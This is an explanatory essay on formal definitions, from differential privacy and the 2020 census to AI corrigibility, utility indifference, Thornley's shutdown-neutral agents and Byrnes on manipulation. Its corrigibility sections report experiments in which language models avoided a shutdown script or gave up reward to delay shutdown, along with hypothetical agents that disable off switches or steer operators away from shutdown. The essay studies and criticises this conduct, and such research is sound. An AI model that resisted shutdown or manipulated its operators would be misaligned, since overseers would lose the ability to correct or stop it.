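k-anonymity, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness are all properties of a published table, whereas privacy depends on what the procedure that produced the table lets others learn about a person. Imagine that the clinic labels Anna's group "30–39" if she has hepatitis and "30–40" if she doesn't. Either table is 3-anonymous, but anyone who knows the rule can read Anna's diagnosis from the label. Nobody could find this leak by examining the table alone. In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, made a similar criticism when they called k-anonymity a "syntactic" property that does not immediately capture what privacy means.

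The statistician Tore Dalenius had suggested a more ambitious goal in 1977, that a database should reveal nothing about a person that people couldn't learn without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that an exact version of this goal is unattainable. A study may find, for example, that smoking is linked to heart disease. Anyone who knows that Carl smokes will think him more likely to have heart disease, even if Carl took no part in the study. Preventing this would mean preventing the study from finding anything. Dwork therefore proposed to limit only the additional risk to people from having their data included.

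A randomized procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

The publisher chooses the number ε (epsilon). If ε is small, every result is almost as likely with one version of Anna's record as with another, so people can learn little about her record from the result.

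The inequality must hold for every possible result, not just on average. Suppose a procedure picks one person at random from a million and publishes their whole record. Changing Anna's record affects the outcome only one time in a million, so on average the procedure seems almost harmless, yet it always exposes somebody completely. It fails the inequality for every ε, because the result "Anna has hepatitis" has a positive probability if her record says so and zero probability if it doesn't.

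### Randomized response

Survey researchers have used a procedure of this kind since the 1960s. An interviewer asks people whether they have taken an illegal drug, and each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. Each person therefore gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

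Someone who has taken the drug says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of the larger probability to the smaller is 3 for either answer, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If you thought there was a 1 percent chance that Carl had taken the drug, hearing him say "yes" should raise your estimate to only about 3 percent.

The survey can still estimate the share of the group that has taken the drug. If a share p of people have taken the drug, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 350 of 1,000 people say "yes", p is about 20 percent. The coin tosses make this estimate less precise, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points instead of 1.3.

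An organization that people trust with their true answers can publish much more accurate totals. One person's answer changes a count by at most 1, and Dwork and colleagues showed that a small random error, drawn from a suitable distribution, can hide that change. With ε = ln 3, the published count is off by more than 5 in one release out of 243.

Separate releases no longer cause an unlimited loss of privacy. If Carl answers the question twice with new coin tosses, he says "yes" both times with probability 9/16 if he has taken the drug and 1/16 if he hasn't. The ratio is 9, or 3 × 3. In general, the probability of two independent results is the product of their probabilities, so the combined ratio is at most

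e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

The values of ε add up even if two clinics publish without knowing about each other. Unlimited publication is still unsafe, since ten "yes" answers would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. But a publisher can limit the total in advance, by setting a privacy budget, and stop publishing when the total reaches that limit. Ganta and colleagues also show that the guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows. With a small ε, the attacker reaches nearly the same conclusions about Anna whether or not the data include her record.

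### The choice of ε and the 2020 census

The definition doesn't specify how large ε may be. Dwork and colleagues called it "a parameter chosen by policy". Theorists often recommend a value of about 1, according to OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys*. At that value a release can multiply the odds by at most 2.7, but at 10 the limit is about 22,000. An organization that describes its data as differentially private without stating ε has therefore promised very little. Carnap's λ was also a free number, but the choice of ε affects how well people are protected.

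The United States census became the most prominent test. Dwork and Smith recall in *Differential Privacy for Statistics* (2009) that they had the Census Bureau in mind as the trusted organization when the work began in 2002. The Bureau later tried to reconstruct individual records from its published 2010 census tables. About 46 percent of the reconstructed records matched real ones exactly on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. By linking the records to commercial data, the Bureau correctly identified about 17 percent of the population. It adopted a version of differential privacy for the 2020 census.

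The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that chance would produce many of the matches. If nearly everyone on a block is white, for example, guessing "white" will usually be right. This objection is consistent with the idea behind differential privacy, which doesn't count a guess as a loss of privacy if someone could have guessed equally well without the person's record. The objection weakens the evidence that the old tables were dangerous, but doesn't show that they were safe for people who differ from their neighbours.

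For the 2020 tables used to draw voting districts, the Bureau set a total ε of about 17 for the data on people, which allows a factor of about 28 million. A real attacker would probably learn far less than this worst-case limit, but the formal guarantee alone offers hardly any reassurance. Many users still found the data too inaccurate. The random error needed to protect a count doesn't shrink with the population, so an error of five people hardly matters in a city but is serious in a village of twenty. Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the Bureau from using the method, but a federal court refused to block it.

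The dispute has since moved from the size of the errors to whether the Bureau may add any. Wang (2026) reports in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that a new order bans the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using statistical noise to protect privacy. Dwork (2026) writes in *An American privacy emergency* that the order, which the Secretary of Commerce issued on 4 June, limits both agencies to techniques from the early 1970s. Dwork expects fewer or less useful statistics, weaker privacy protection, or both. Census officials have conceded that they will not be able to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

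The order is weak evidence about whether differential privacy is the right definition, because it also bans noise that agencies add for other reasons and by other methods. An agency can still protect people without noise by publishing less detail, which is how k-anonymity works.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

Since 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has argued that privacy means an appropriate flow of information, a view she calls contextual integrity. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her hepatitis, but not to tell her employer.

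Differential privacy can be both stricter and looser than this view. The doctor's letter to the specialist reveals Anna's diagnosis exactly, so it fails the inequality for every ε, yet it doesn't violate her privacy. Suppose an insurer learns from differentially private statistics that hepatitis is common in Anna's district, and raises everyone's premiums there. Many people would consider this an inappropriate use of medical data. But Anna would almost certainly have paid the same without her data in the statistics, so by the definition she has lost almost no privacy.

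Dwork acknowledges in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that people usually connect a loss of privacy with a failure to control who gets information, where it flows or how it is used. Even when all of this is under control, published statistics about a group can expose its members. Differential privacy addresses the problem of keeping such statistics accurate without exposing anyone. The definition is not wrong for that purpose, but it is an incomplete account of privacy, much as Aristotle's syllogisms were an incomplete account of deduction.

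This defence works only if people remember what the definition leaves out. A company could track its customers without asking them, publish only differentially private statistics, and truthfully advertise that it uses the strictest mathematical standard of privacy. Contextual integrity would cover the tracking, but it doesn't provide a number for the company to calculate. In 2006 Nissenbaum and several computer scientists expressed rules about information flow in formal logic, so that a program could check whether an organization follows them. Someone still has to supply the rules, and people often disagree about what the rules should be for new kinds of data.

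## Defining an AI that accepts correction and does not manipulate

Differential privacy gives an exact guarantee about one part of what people mean by privacy. AI safety researchers also want an exact guarantee that an AI system will let its operators correct it or switch it off, and will not steer their preferences. They have proposed definitions for parts of this goal, but nobody knows yet whether any of these definitions will prove adequate.

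*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) informally describes a "corrigible" AI as one that tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to change it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage, and any new systems it builds are also corrigible.

Most goals give a system a reason to resist correction and manipulate people. A system with a mistaken goal will achieve more of that goal if its programmers never correct the mistake. For example, a system that maximizes a factory's output will produce less if its operators switch it off for repairs.

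*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of cases. Researchers at Google DeepMind later got three leading models to comply every time by strengthening the shutdown instruction and explaining how to follow it. The models in the original experiment had also been told to solve the problems, so those that avoided shutdown may have been resisting correction or just following the clearer of two instructions. A definition of corrigibility would have to distinguish these two cases.

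### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI with uncertain motives and a person ready to blow it up at the first sign of trouble. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to being blown up, so that it would have no reason to try.

Soares and colleagues analysed this proposal in a simple model. An agent takes a first action, a₁. Its programmers then either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a second action. One utility function, U_N, scores results by the agent's normal goal, which may contain mistakes. Another, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a function U that meets five requirements:

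1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

A fixed reward for shutting down does not work. If the reward is too small, the agent will try to protect the button from its programmers. If it is too large, the agent will try to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing harm until someone presses the button. Utility indifference therefore adjusts the reward to the agent's expectations:

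U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if someone does

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed, a₁] − E[U_S | pressed, a₁]

E is the expected value. Suppose that after some first action, the agent expects 100 points if it keeps running and 20 if it shuts down. The correction f is then 80, so the agent expects 100 points either way and will not give up any points to change the chance that someone presses the button. When someone presses it, the agent shuts down, because its second action cannot change f and shutting down scores best on U_S. This meets requirement 1. It also meets requirement 5 in a sense, because until someone presses the button, the agent acts like one that maximizes U_N and is certain that nobody will press it.

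But the agent will not preserve its own off switch. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery and can include a function that stops the machines when someone presses the button. Including the function lowers U_N by one point, while leaving it out lowers U_S by 1,000 points if there is a shutdown.

| | With stop function | Without stop function |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
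| U_S if someone presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if someone presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves the function out because the correction compensates it for the dangerous shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove that it does so no matter how small the saving or how large the damage, so the proposal fails requirement 4.

It also fails requirements 2 and 3. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of U_N, given that nobody presses, is 10. The correction also gives the agent 10 points when the arm presses the button, so the agent expects 10 points instead of 5 and builds the arm. By the same reasoning, it would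 remove a device that pressed the button after heads. An agent that cannot reach its button might do something destructive after every bad outcome so that people would press the button.

The results also depend on how one sets the compensation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives an agent the reward it would expect to receive after reaching the button. Such an agent may still gain by taking a route that avoids the button.

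Soares and colleagues reported the failures themselves and called the problem "wide open". They thought a different treatment of hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but the machinery problem was harder because the method depends on compensating the agent. Utility indifference is wrong as a definition of corrigibility, and they could show this because they had written down the requirements first.

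The requirements are less clear when they conflict. An agent should put some effort into keeping its machines stoppable, but if it put no limit on that effort, it might use up valuable resources checking them again and again. It is also unclear what "shutting down" means for an agent halfway through constructing a building, since cranes that stop at once could endanger people nearby. Until someone settles such cases, nobody can fully check a formula against requirements 4 and 5. A sound successor would have to pass the machinery and coin tests, and then tests its designers had not seen.

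### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley works on the narrower problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. In 2024 Thornley proved that, under some common assumptions about rational choice, an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it expects to do better by running, and will try to press it if it expects to do worse. The agent does neither only when it expects to do equally well either way, and a small improvement to either outcome breaks the tie.

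One assumption behind this difficulty is that the agent's preferences are complete, which roughly means that if it has no preference between two options, any improvement to one of them creates a preference. Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. A trajectory is one possible "life" of an agent, and its length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, has two parts:

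- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preferences by behaviour: an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. For example, an agent might always choose making 100 paperclips in two days over making 6 in two days, but choose at random between either of these and making 5 in one day. No single utility scale can describe these choices, because the one-day option would have to score the same as both two-day options, even though the agent prefers one of those to the other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for such incomplete preferences, but starts from a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's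 preferences.

An agent that resisted shutdown at random would be dangerous. But Thornley argues that, outside simple tests, an agent can usually only make an early shutdown more or less likely. Thornley also assumes that an agent will not give anything up to make one outcome more likely than another if it has no preference between them. Together with some other conditions, this implies what Thornley calls Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between earlier and later shutdown.

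A test question shows how this works. A model has to summarize a legal case and can spend time on a script that makes an early shutdown less likely, which lowers the quality of its summary:

| | Does not write the script | Writes the script |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 65% | 25% |
| Score if shutdown is early | 3 | 1 |
| Score if shutdown is late | 9 | 7 |
| Expected score | 5.1 | 5.5 |

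An agent that maximizes its expected score writes the script. A neutral agent does not, because it compares 3 with 1 and 9 with 7, and the script makes things worse in both cases.

In *Towards shutdownable agents* (corrected October 2026), Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested four language models with questions like this. In training, a model received less reward for choosing the same length repeatedly, and it could not see its earlier choices, so it learned to choose lengths at random. Models trained with an ordinary reward gave something up to delay shutdown in 86 to 98 percent of their answers. With the new training, the figure was 66 to 93 percent. When delaying shutdown raised the expected score only slightly, the new training reduced the share by 17 to 27 percentage points, and two models fell below half. General randomness would push the share towards half, not below it,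 so the models seem to have learned something about shutdown, though they still often gave something up to delay it.

Even a perfectly neutral agent could block its own shutdown, because Thornley's argument requires that resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. If the cheapest place for a paperclip factory is on top of the off switch, a neutral agent will build there. Thornley considers this a minor problem, because people can install several switches. POST also does not guarantee that an agent will build only agents that obey shutdown commands. Utility indifference had the same problem with the machinery. The proposal's defenders reply that the easiest agent for a neutral agent to build is a copy of itself, which would also be neutral. They also expect people to notice any attempt to build a different kind of agent, because a neutral agent would not use resources to hide it.

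Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform badly. In one example, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more moves and the chance to collect more coins. A neutral agent presses the button only about half the time, and would still do so only about half the time if the extra moves offered a thousand coins. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who argues that they should not pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid. This argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

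Thornley has answered a similar comparison. The tax dodger would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail, whereas a neutral agent has no preference between a short life and a long one. So the agent's choice fits its own preferences, but the user may still want the extra coins. *Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges this. It measures "usefulness" as the share of the best possible score for the length the agent chose, so an agent can be rated perfectly useful while missing most of the coins. This should be less of a problem for ordinary planning. Under a further condition, a neutral agent can still give up a dollar today to earn its user three tomorrow, if this does not affect when it shuts down.

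Thorstad also doubts that agents need this treatment. A dog may want to eat something it finds on a walk but still drop it when told to. A request to shut down could likewise change an agent's preferences, because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and the agent may care about what people ask. This would fail for an agent that Soares and colleagues described. Its programmers tell it to maximize people's inner satisfaction, expecting that they can always complain if something goes wrong. The agent starts drugging people and, because the drugs work, resists being turned off. Thornley intends POST as a safeguard for cases like this, in which training has given an agent the wrong goals. Whether POST is worth the lost performance depends on how common such cases will be.

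Thornley and Thorstad agree on how a neutral agent will behave in the coin game but disagree about whether that behaviour is worth having. The definition is therefore clear enough to test and does not look premature for the narrow problem. It would gain support if the training carried over to software agents with real tools and worked better than training them directly not to resist. If capable neutral agents still found easy ways to resist, that would show the definition is wrong. But adopting POST as a definition of corrigibility would be premature, because corrigibility, as Thorstad notes, also includes honesty and repairing safety measures.

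### Byrnes's argument about manipulation

An AI can avoid shutdown by disabling the button or by talking its operators out of pressing it. Neutrality rules out sacrificing anything to do either, but persuasion may require no sacrifice if the AI is already talking to them. Soares and colleagues had modelled manipulation as an action that requires the agent to give something up and makes its programmers less likely to press the button. They warned that these conditions were neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An agent that takes extra trouble to make a new machine stoppable may reassure its programmers without manipulating them, and some manipulation requires no sacrifice.

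In May 2026, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, argued that there may be no good definition. People's long-term goals are partly unsettled, and other people can change them through good advice or manipulation. Byrnes thinks people tell the two apart using a mistaken picture of free will.

In this picture, a person's will is where a chain of causes begins. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the action back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. If Ahmed knew what the button did, they trace it back to Ahmed's will. They use the same picture for "empowerment", meaning that a person's will is carried out, and for "corrigibility", meaning that the operators' will continues to determine what the AI does. But everything people want has earlier causes, including their biology and what others have told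 them, so the chain never begins with a person's will.

Byrnes adds that people tend to call an influence "advice" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. People who are good at changing what others want often describe this as inspiration or leadership. Byrnes fears that a capable AI would do the same. The better it could predict people, the less use it would have for the idea of an uncaused will. It might gradually change what people want while classifying this as helpful advice.

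It does not follow that the distinction is empty. Everyday ideas about physics are partly wrong too, but many of them have exact counterparts in real physics. Byrnes accepts this, and looks for a counterpart to manipulation among existing proposals:

- Comparison with doing nothing. Max Harms suggested in 2024 that an AI should get a penalty for making people's values differ from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Harms offered this only as a stopgap, since it would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objects that plain facts can also change what people want.
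- Vingean agency. On this definition, something is an agent if people can predict its results more easily than the steps it takes, as when they expect a chess master to win but cannot guess the moves. Byrnes points out that someone whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting paperclips could still make clever and surprising plans to get them. The person would remain an agent in this sense.
- Not optimizing for what people come to want. The AI would provide information but not aim at any particular effect on people's desires. Byrnes thinks this matches ordinary intuitions well. But to explain something new and difficult, an AI has to care whether people understand it, and what people believe affects what they want.
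- Impact penalties. Changing someone's goals usually has large effects, so penalizing large effects would discourage manipulation. It would also discourage good advice, which can change a person's life just as much.

Byrnes also rejects the idea that an AI could learn to protect its own goals and then extend the same protection to people. An AI that wants paperclips has a fixed goal to defend, whereas people are still working out what they want and need room to change their minds.

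Harms replied that the stopgap concerns only people's basic values. An AI could still tell someone that a shop is closed, even though this changes their plans. That answers the simplest version of Byrnes's objection, but some facts do change basic values. Someone who learns how farmers treat animals may come to care about animals for the first time, and Harms's penalty would apply to an AI that told them.

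The objection to not optimizing for people's desires shows that a complete ban would make an AI less useful, but not that the ban is incoherent. One could allow an AI to try to influence what people understand but forbid it to try to influence what they decide. As a reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out, an AI with false beliefs could still sincerely teach them, but that is a problem of accuracy more than of manipulation.

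### Whether a coherent concept lies nearby

Readers of the essay proposed definitions that do not mention free will. One suggested that one party deceives another when it passes on falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give the other false beliefs, and the other's resulting actions serve the deceiver's aims, which covers Bob and the button. Another reader noted that someone can steer people with selected truths that make all of their beliefs more accurate. For example, an assistant might mention the cost of downtime only when its operators are thinking of switching it off.

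Another reply came from control theory, which engineers use to design thermostats and autopilots. A thermostat controls for temperature because it counteracts whatever moves the room away from its setting, which one can check by opening a window. "Controlling for" therefore has an exact meaning, even though the thermostat's behaviour is entirely caused.

The same kind of test could work for persuasion. Researchers could vary an operator's reasons for wanting to shut down an AI and see how the AI's arguments change. Suppose the AI stresses its accuracy to an operator who worries about errors, and the cost of downtime to one who worries about security, but makes neither point to operators who already want to keep it running. That would be evidence that it is controlling for staying on. But a teacher who tries one explanation after another is also controlling for the student's understanding.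 The test can detect steering, but people would still have to decide which kinds to allow.

Byrnes answered that an everyday idea can be incoherent while a similar, well-defined one captures many of its connotations, and that it is pointless to argue over whether the second is "really" the first. Carnap would have agreed, since an explication does not need to preserve everything in the original idea. The replacement should be judged by whether it protects people from what worried them. A definition based on control would help with an AI that argues against its own shutdown, but less with one that slowly changes a whole society's values, because nobody can rerun a society with different reasons and compare the results.

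Researchers could also test Byrnes's claim about approval without first defining manipulation. They could show people the same conversation with different endings and ask whether it was manipulative. If the answers mostly depended on whether people liked the ending, people would be using the word to express little more than disapproval, and any exact definition would be premature. If people agreed with each other whichever ending they saw, researchers could use their answers as test cases for a definition. People probably already agree about lies such as Bob's, so a definition of deception is less likely to be premature than one of manipulation as a whole.

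Some philosophers have long defined control over one's actions without assuming an uncaused will. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control what they do if they respond to reasons through a mechanism that is their own. One could then define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's response to reasons. This would distinguish a good argument from a drug, which Vingean agency cannot do. But a brainwashed person may respond very well to reasons for making paperclips, so one would also have to determine when a mechanism counts as someone's own, which is close to the question Byrnes started with.

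### Testing the specification trap

Spizzirri's own argument is much broader, and applies to any method that represents human values as a formal object and trains an AI to optimize for it. The object might be a utility function, a reward model learned from people's choices or a list of written principles. Spizzirri argues that no such method can by itself keep an AI aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. The argument combines three ideas from philosophy:

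- Facts do not entail values. Data about what people choose cannot establish what an AI ought to do, since someone may choose from conviction, habit or confusion.
- Values conflict and have no common measure. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, whose conditional had defeated Ayer's first criterion of meaning, held that there is no single scale for ranking goods such as liberty and equality. A utility function puts every outcome on one scale.
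- Concepts change. Spizzirri extends the frame problem to values, arguing that an AI's own use creates situations that its definitions did not anticipate. "Transparency" might mean giving clear explanations until an AI can give clear explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer.

Spizzirri calls the combination a trap because each solution seems to need the others first. For instance, learning values from data requires people's choices to be consistent, which conflicting values prevent.

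People can choose a goal despite the gap between facts and values. Programmers who require an AI to shut down when someone presses a button are deciding what they want, not deducing it from data. Data about people's choices can also support a conclusion about values without entailing it. The Vienna Circle's first criterion failed because it required observations to entail scientific laws, and a similar requirement for values would be too strict.

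Berlin's view counts against a single utility function, but incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked, can also be formalized. Spizzirri replies that an AI must still choose one option when it acts, and that choosing arbitrarily gives up the claim to follow human values. But if choosing without a ranking means failing to follow human values, then people fail too, because they also have to choose when their values conflict. A parent who can't rank honesty against kindness, for example, still says something to the child.

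The argument about changing concepts is the strongest of the three, and it resembles much of what went wrong with earlier definitions. But people knew long before AI that a convincing explanation can be false. A definition of transparency that overlooked this used clear explanations as a proxy for honest ones, and looking for cases where the two differ could have revealed the fault. Changing concepts are also a reason to want corrigible systems, since people can then revise a definition that no longer fits. Spizzirri answers that revision only turns a fixed trap into a moving one. That objection would be decisive if each version had to last forever, but it is weaker if people can replace a version before it does serious harm.

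Spizzirri narrows the conclusion with two concessions. The first is that current methods do make systems more helpful and honest, so the argument shows that they are limited, not that they are useless. The second is that Spizzirri's preferred alternative, in which an AI develops values through interaction, also requires people to specify its training environment and what counts as success. Checking whether the resulting values are genuine would be at least as hard as before. Spizzirri says that researchers can study and manage these risks, whereas the faults of formal specification are permanent, but does not show why study would help with only one of these problems.

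The argument applies only partly to corrigibility, because it does not try to represent everything people value. But defining corrigibility still requires value judgments about what share of its resources an agent should use to keep its machines stoppable and which kinds of persuasion to allow.

Spizzirri's claim would be easier to judge with an exact account of "robust alignment", which the essay describes only as keeping the same underlying commitments in new conditions. But Spizzirri does make a testable prediction, that a system which merely imitates good values will behave like one that has them in familiar conditions but not in new ones. It would count against the trap if systems trained on written principles kept to them with new tools, in situations far from their training, and when they had something to gain by cheating. It would count in the trap's favour if each improvement in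 ability exposed new failures that better principles and data could not fix.

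## Signs that a definition is premature, tested on the cases

Anyone who proposes a formal definition of manipulation would like to find out that it is premature before other people rely on it. Wentworth and Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, suggested several ways to check a new definition, and the earlier cases suggest others. They come down to six questions:

1. Single formula: do the informal requirements leave only one formula?
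2. Search for failure: does the definition survive absurd inputs and a deliberate attempt to break it?
3. Unlike uses: does it fit at least three uses that have little in common?
4. Redescription: do its verdicts stay the same when someone describes the same facts differently?
5. Independent routes: do people who start from different ideas arrive at it?
6. Pressure: does it hold up when someone searches hard for whatever scores best on it?

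### Requirements that leave a single formula

In Wentworth's fable about the telephone engineers, from *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?* (2021), the statistician Karl Pearson recommends the square of the correlation as a measure of information. It is 0 when one quantity contains no information about the other, and when it is 1, each quantity determines the other. It is also symmetric and easy to calculate. But the fourth power of the correlation has all these properties too, so they are no reason to choose the square over it. Wentworth compares informal requirements to equations. If the equations have many solutions and someone picks one arbitrarily, there is little reason to expect it to match the concept in new cases.

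Claude Shannon did better with entropy, his measure of uncertainty about which of several events will happen. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) sets out three requirements:

- A small change in the probabilities changes the uncertainty only slightly.
- If all the events are equally likely, more events mean more uncertainty.
- If someone splits a choice into two successive choices, the total uncertainty is that of the first choice plus that of the second, weighted by how often the second arises.

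In Shannon's example, three events have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One could also toss a fair coin for the first event and, if it doesn't happen, choose between the other two with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The second choice arises half the time, so the third requirement says that

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3)

In bits, this is 1 + ½ × 0.918, or about 1.46. Shannon proved that only H = −K Σ p log p meets all three requirements, where the constant K just sets the unit.

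This proof is only as convincing as its requirements. *What can (partition) logic contribute to information theory?* (2016) defends a rival measure, logical entropy, which is the probability that two independent draws give different events, or 1 − Σ p². Logical entropy meets the first two requirements but not the third. In Shannon's example it is 0.61, while the right-hand side of the equation is 0.72. The two sides would agree if the second choice had a weight of 1/4, the probability that both draws reach it. Someone who thought of uncertainty as the chance that two draws differ would find that weight natural and reject Shannon's.

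Shannon wrote that his uniqueness theorem was "in no way necessary" and that the real justification of his definitions would lie in their implications. One implication is that H gives the number of bits per symbol needed to store long messages, which logical entropy does not give. *An axiomatic characterization of mutual information* (Fullwood, 2021) shows that mutual information is likewise the only measure that meets a set of requirements much like those for entropy, plus a new one about combining communication channels.

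A reader asked Wentworth why there should be only one right formula. Wentworth answered that requirements can also pick out a family of formulas, as an equation can describe a sphere instead of a point, but the family then has to match what the concept leaves open. On this view, the free parameter λ in Carnap's inductive logic is a defect only if people think evidence supports a conclusion to one definite degree.

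### Absurd inputs and a withdrawn definition

Shimi describes a habit of rushing to a formula, studying it, and forgetting to check whether it fits the original idea. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021), Shimi recommends distrusting any feeling of certainty about a clean formalization. Shimi also suggests a "pre-mortem", which means assuming the definition is wrong and looking for where it fails. For a definition of goal-directedness, Shimi looked for cases in which a goal and its opposite scored almost the same.

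Shimi had recently made the mistake in a post called "A Behavioral Definition of Goal-Directedness", which gave four numbers for each goal a program might have. They measured how complex the goal is, how widely the program reaches it, how quickly it does so, and how well the goal explains the program's actions. Shimi then rewrote the post as "Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness", with an opening note that it no longer proposed a definition.

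Wentworth still objected to the formulas, and used the one for explanation as an example. At each step, it compares the action the program chose with the best action for reaching the goal, and calculates an error:

(value of the best action − value of the chosen action) / value of the best action

Suppose the best action is worth 10 and the chosen one 8. The error is 2/10, or 20 percent. Adding 90 to every value doesn't change which actions are better or by how much, but the error falls to 2/100, or 2 percent. So this measure of how well a goal explains the behaviour depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

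The scoring Shimi proposed for training makes things worse. A program loses one point for each step before it reaches the goal, so the values are usually negative. If the best action is worth −3 and the chosen one −5, the error is 2/(−3), or about −67 percent. A worse action gives a lower error, so the goal seems to explain it better. Trying the formula on one short route to a goal would have shown this.

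Shimi accepted Wentworth's criticism, and others have continued the work. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues' *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a measure that builds on a method for inferring goals from behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumptions behind such measures and asks how to distinguish having a goal from merely being able to achieve it.

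A good definition can also give results that seem absurd. Warren Weaver, who wrote an introduction to Shannon's theory, pointed out that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information. *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* shows that he did not consider this a fault, because "information" has a special sense in the theory. A critic who took the word in its everyday sense would have rejected one of the most successful definitions of the century. One therefore has to say what a definition is for before looking for its failures.

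### Unlike uses, new descriptions and independent routes

In a reply to *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Wentworth advised working out a concept for one use at a time and then combining the results, which Wentworth compared to locating a point on a map by taking bearings from several places. Wentworth did not expect a good definition from fewer than three uses. The uses should be as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same thing. GPS, the program for the river puzzle, did not meet this standard in 1963, because it had only two subjects and a person had already turned both into positions and moves.

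Shimi's error formula fails when someone redescribes the same preferences, just as c* fails when someone replaces "red" with Goodman's predicate. But Shannon's entropy has a similar problem with quantities that vary continuously. If a length is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 metres, its entropy is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. In centimetres it is log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and in kilometres it is about −9 bits. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* reports this dependence and explains why it does little harm. The rate at which a channel transmits information is a difference between two entropies, and a change of units alters both by the same amount, so engineers can rely on the rate even though they can't rely on either entropy alone.

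Mathematicians gave several equivalent definitions of computability in the 1930s, which is the best-known case of independent routes to the same concept. Wentworth explains in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) that such agreement matters because if a formulation captures what many instances have in common, people should be able to extract it from any of them. Entropy has similar support, since physicists already used the same formula in statistical mechanics.

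### True Names and optimization pressure

The same essay introduces the term "True Name" for a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended under strong optimization pressure. Wentworth illustrates the opposite with a story about a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and huge ones when they rewarded total weight. Both measures work well enough for a factory that makes ordinary nails.

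One might conclude that every approximation eventually fails under pressure. Wentworth showed that this is wrong with a short argument. Let U be what people really want and V a proxy that never differs from U by more than ε. Let a be the option that scores best on V, and b the option that is really best. Then

U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

The outer steps hold because U and V are always within ε of each other, and the middle step holds because a scores at least as well as b on V. If the proxy is never off by more than 3 points, the option that scores highest on it is at most 6 points worse than the best option, however hard anyone searches.

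The proof requires the proxy to be close to the goal everywhere, including for options nobody has tried. The number of nails stops being a good measure of usefulness once the nails are tiny. So testing a proxy on familiar cases, however precisely, does little to predict what a search will find.

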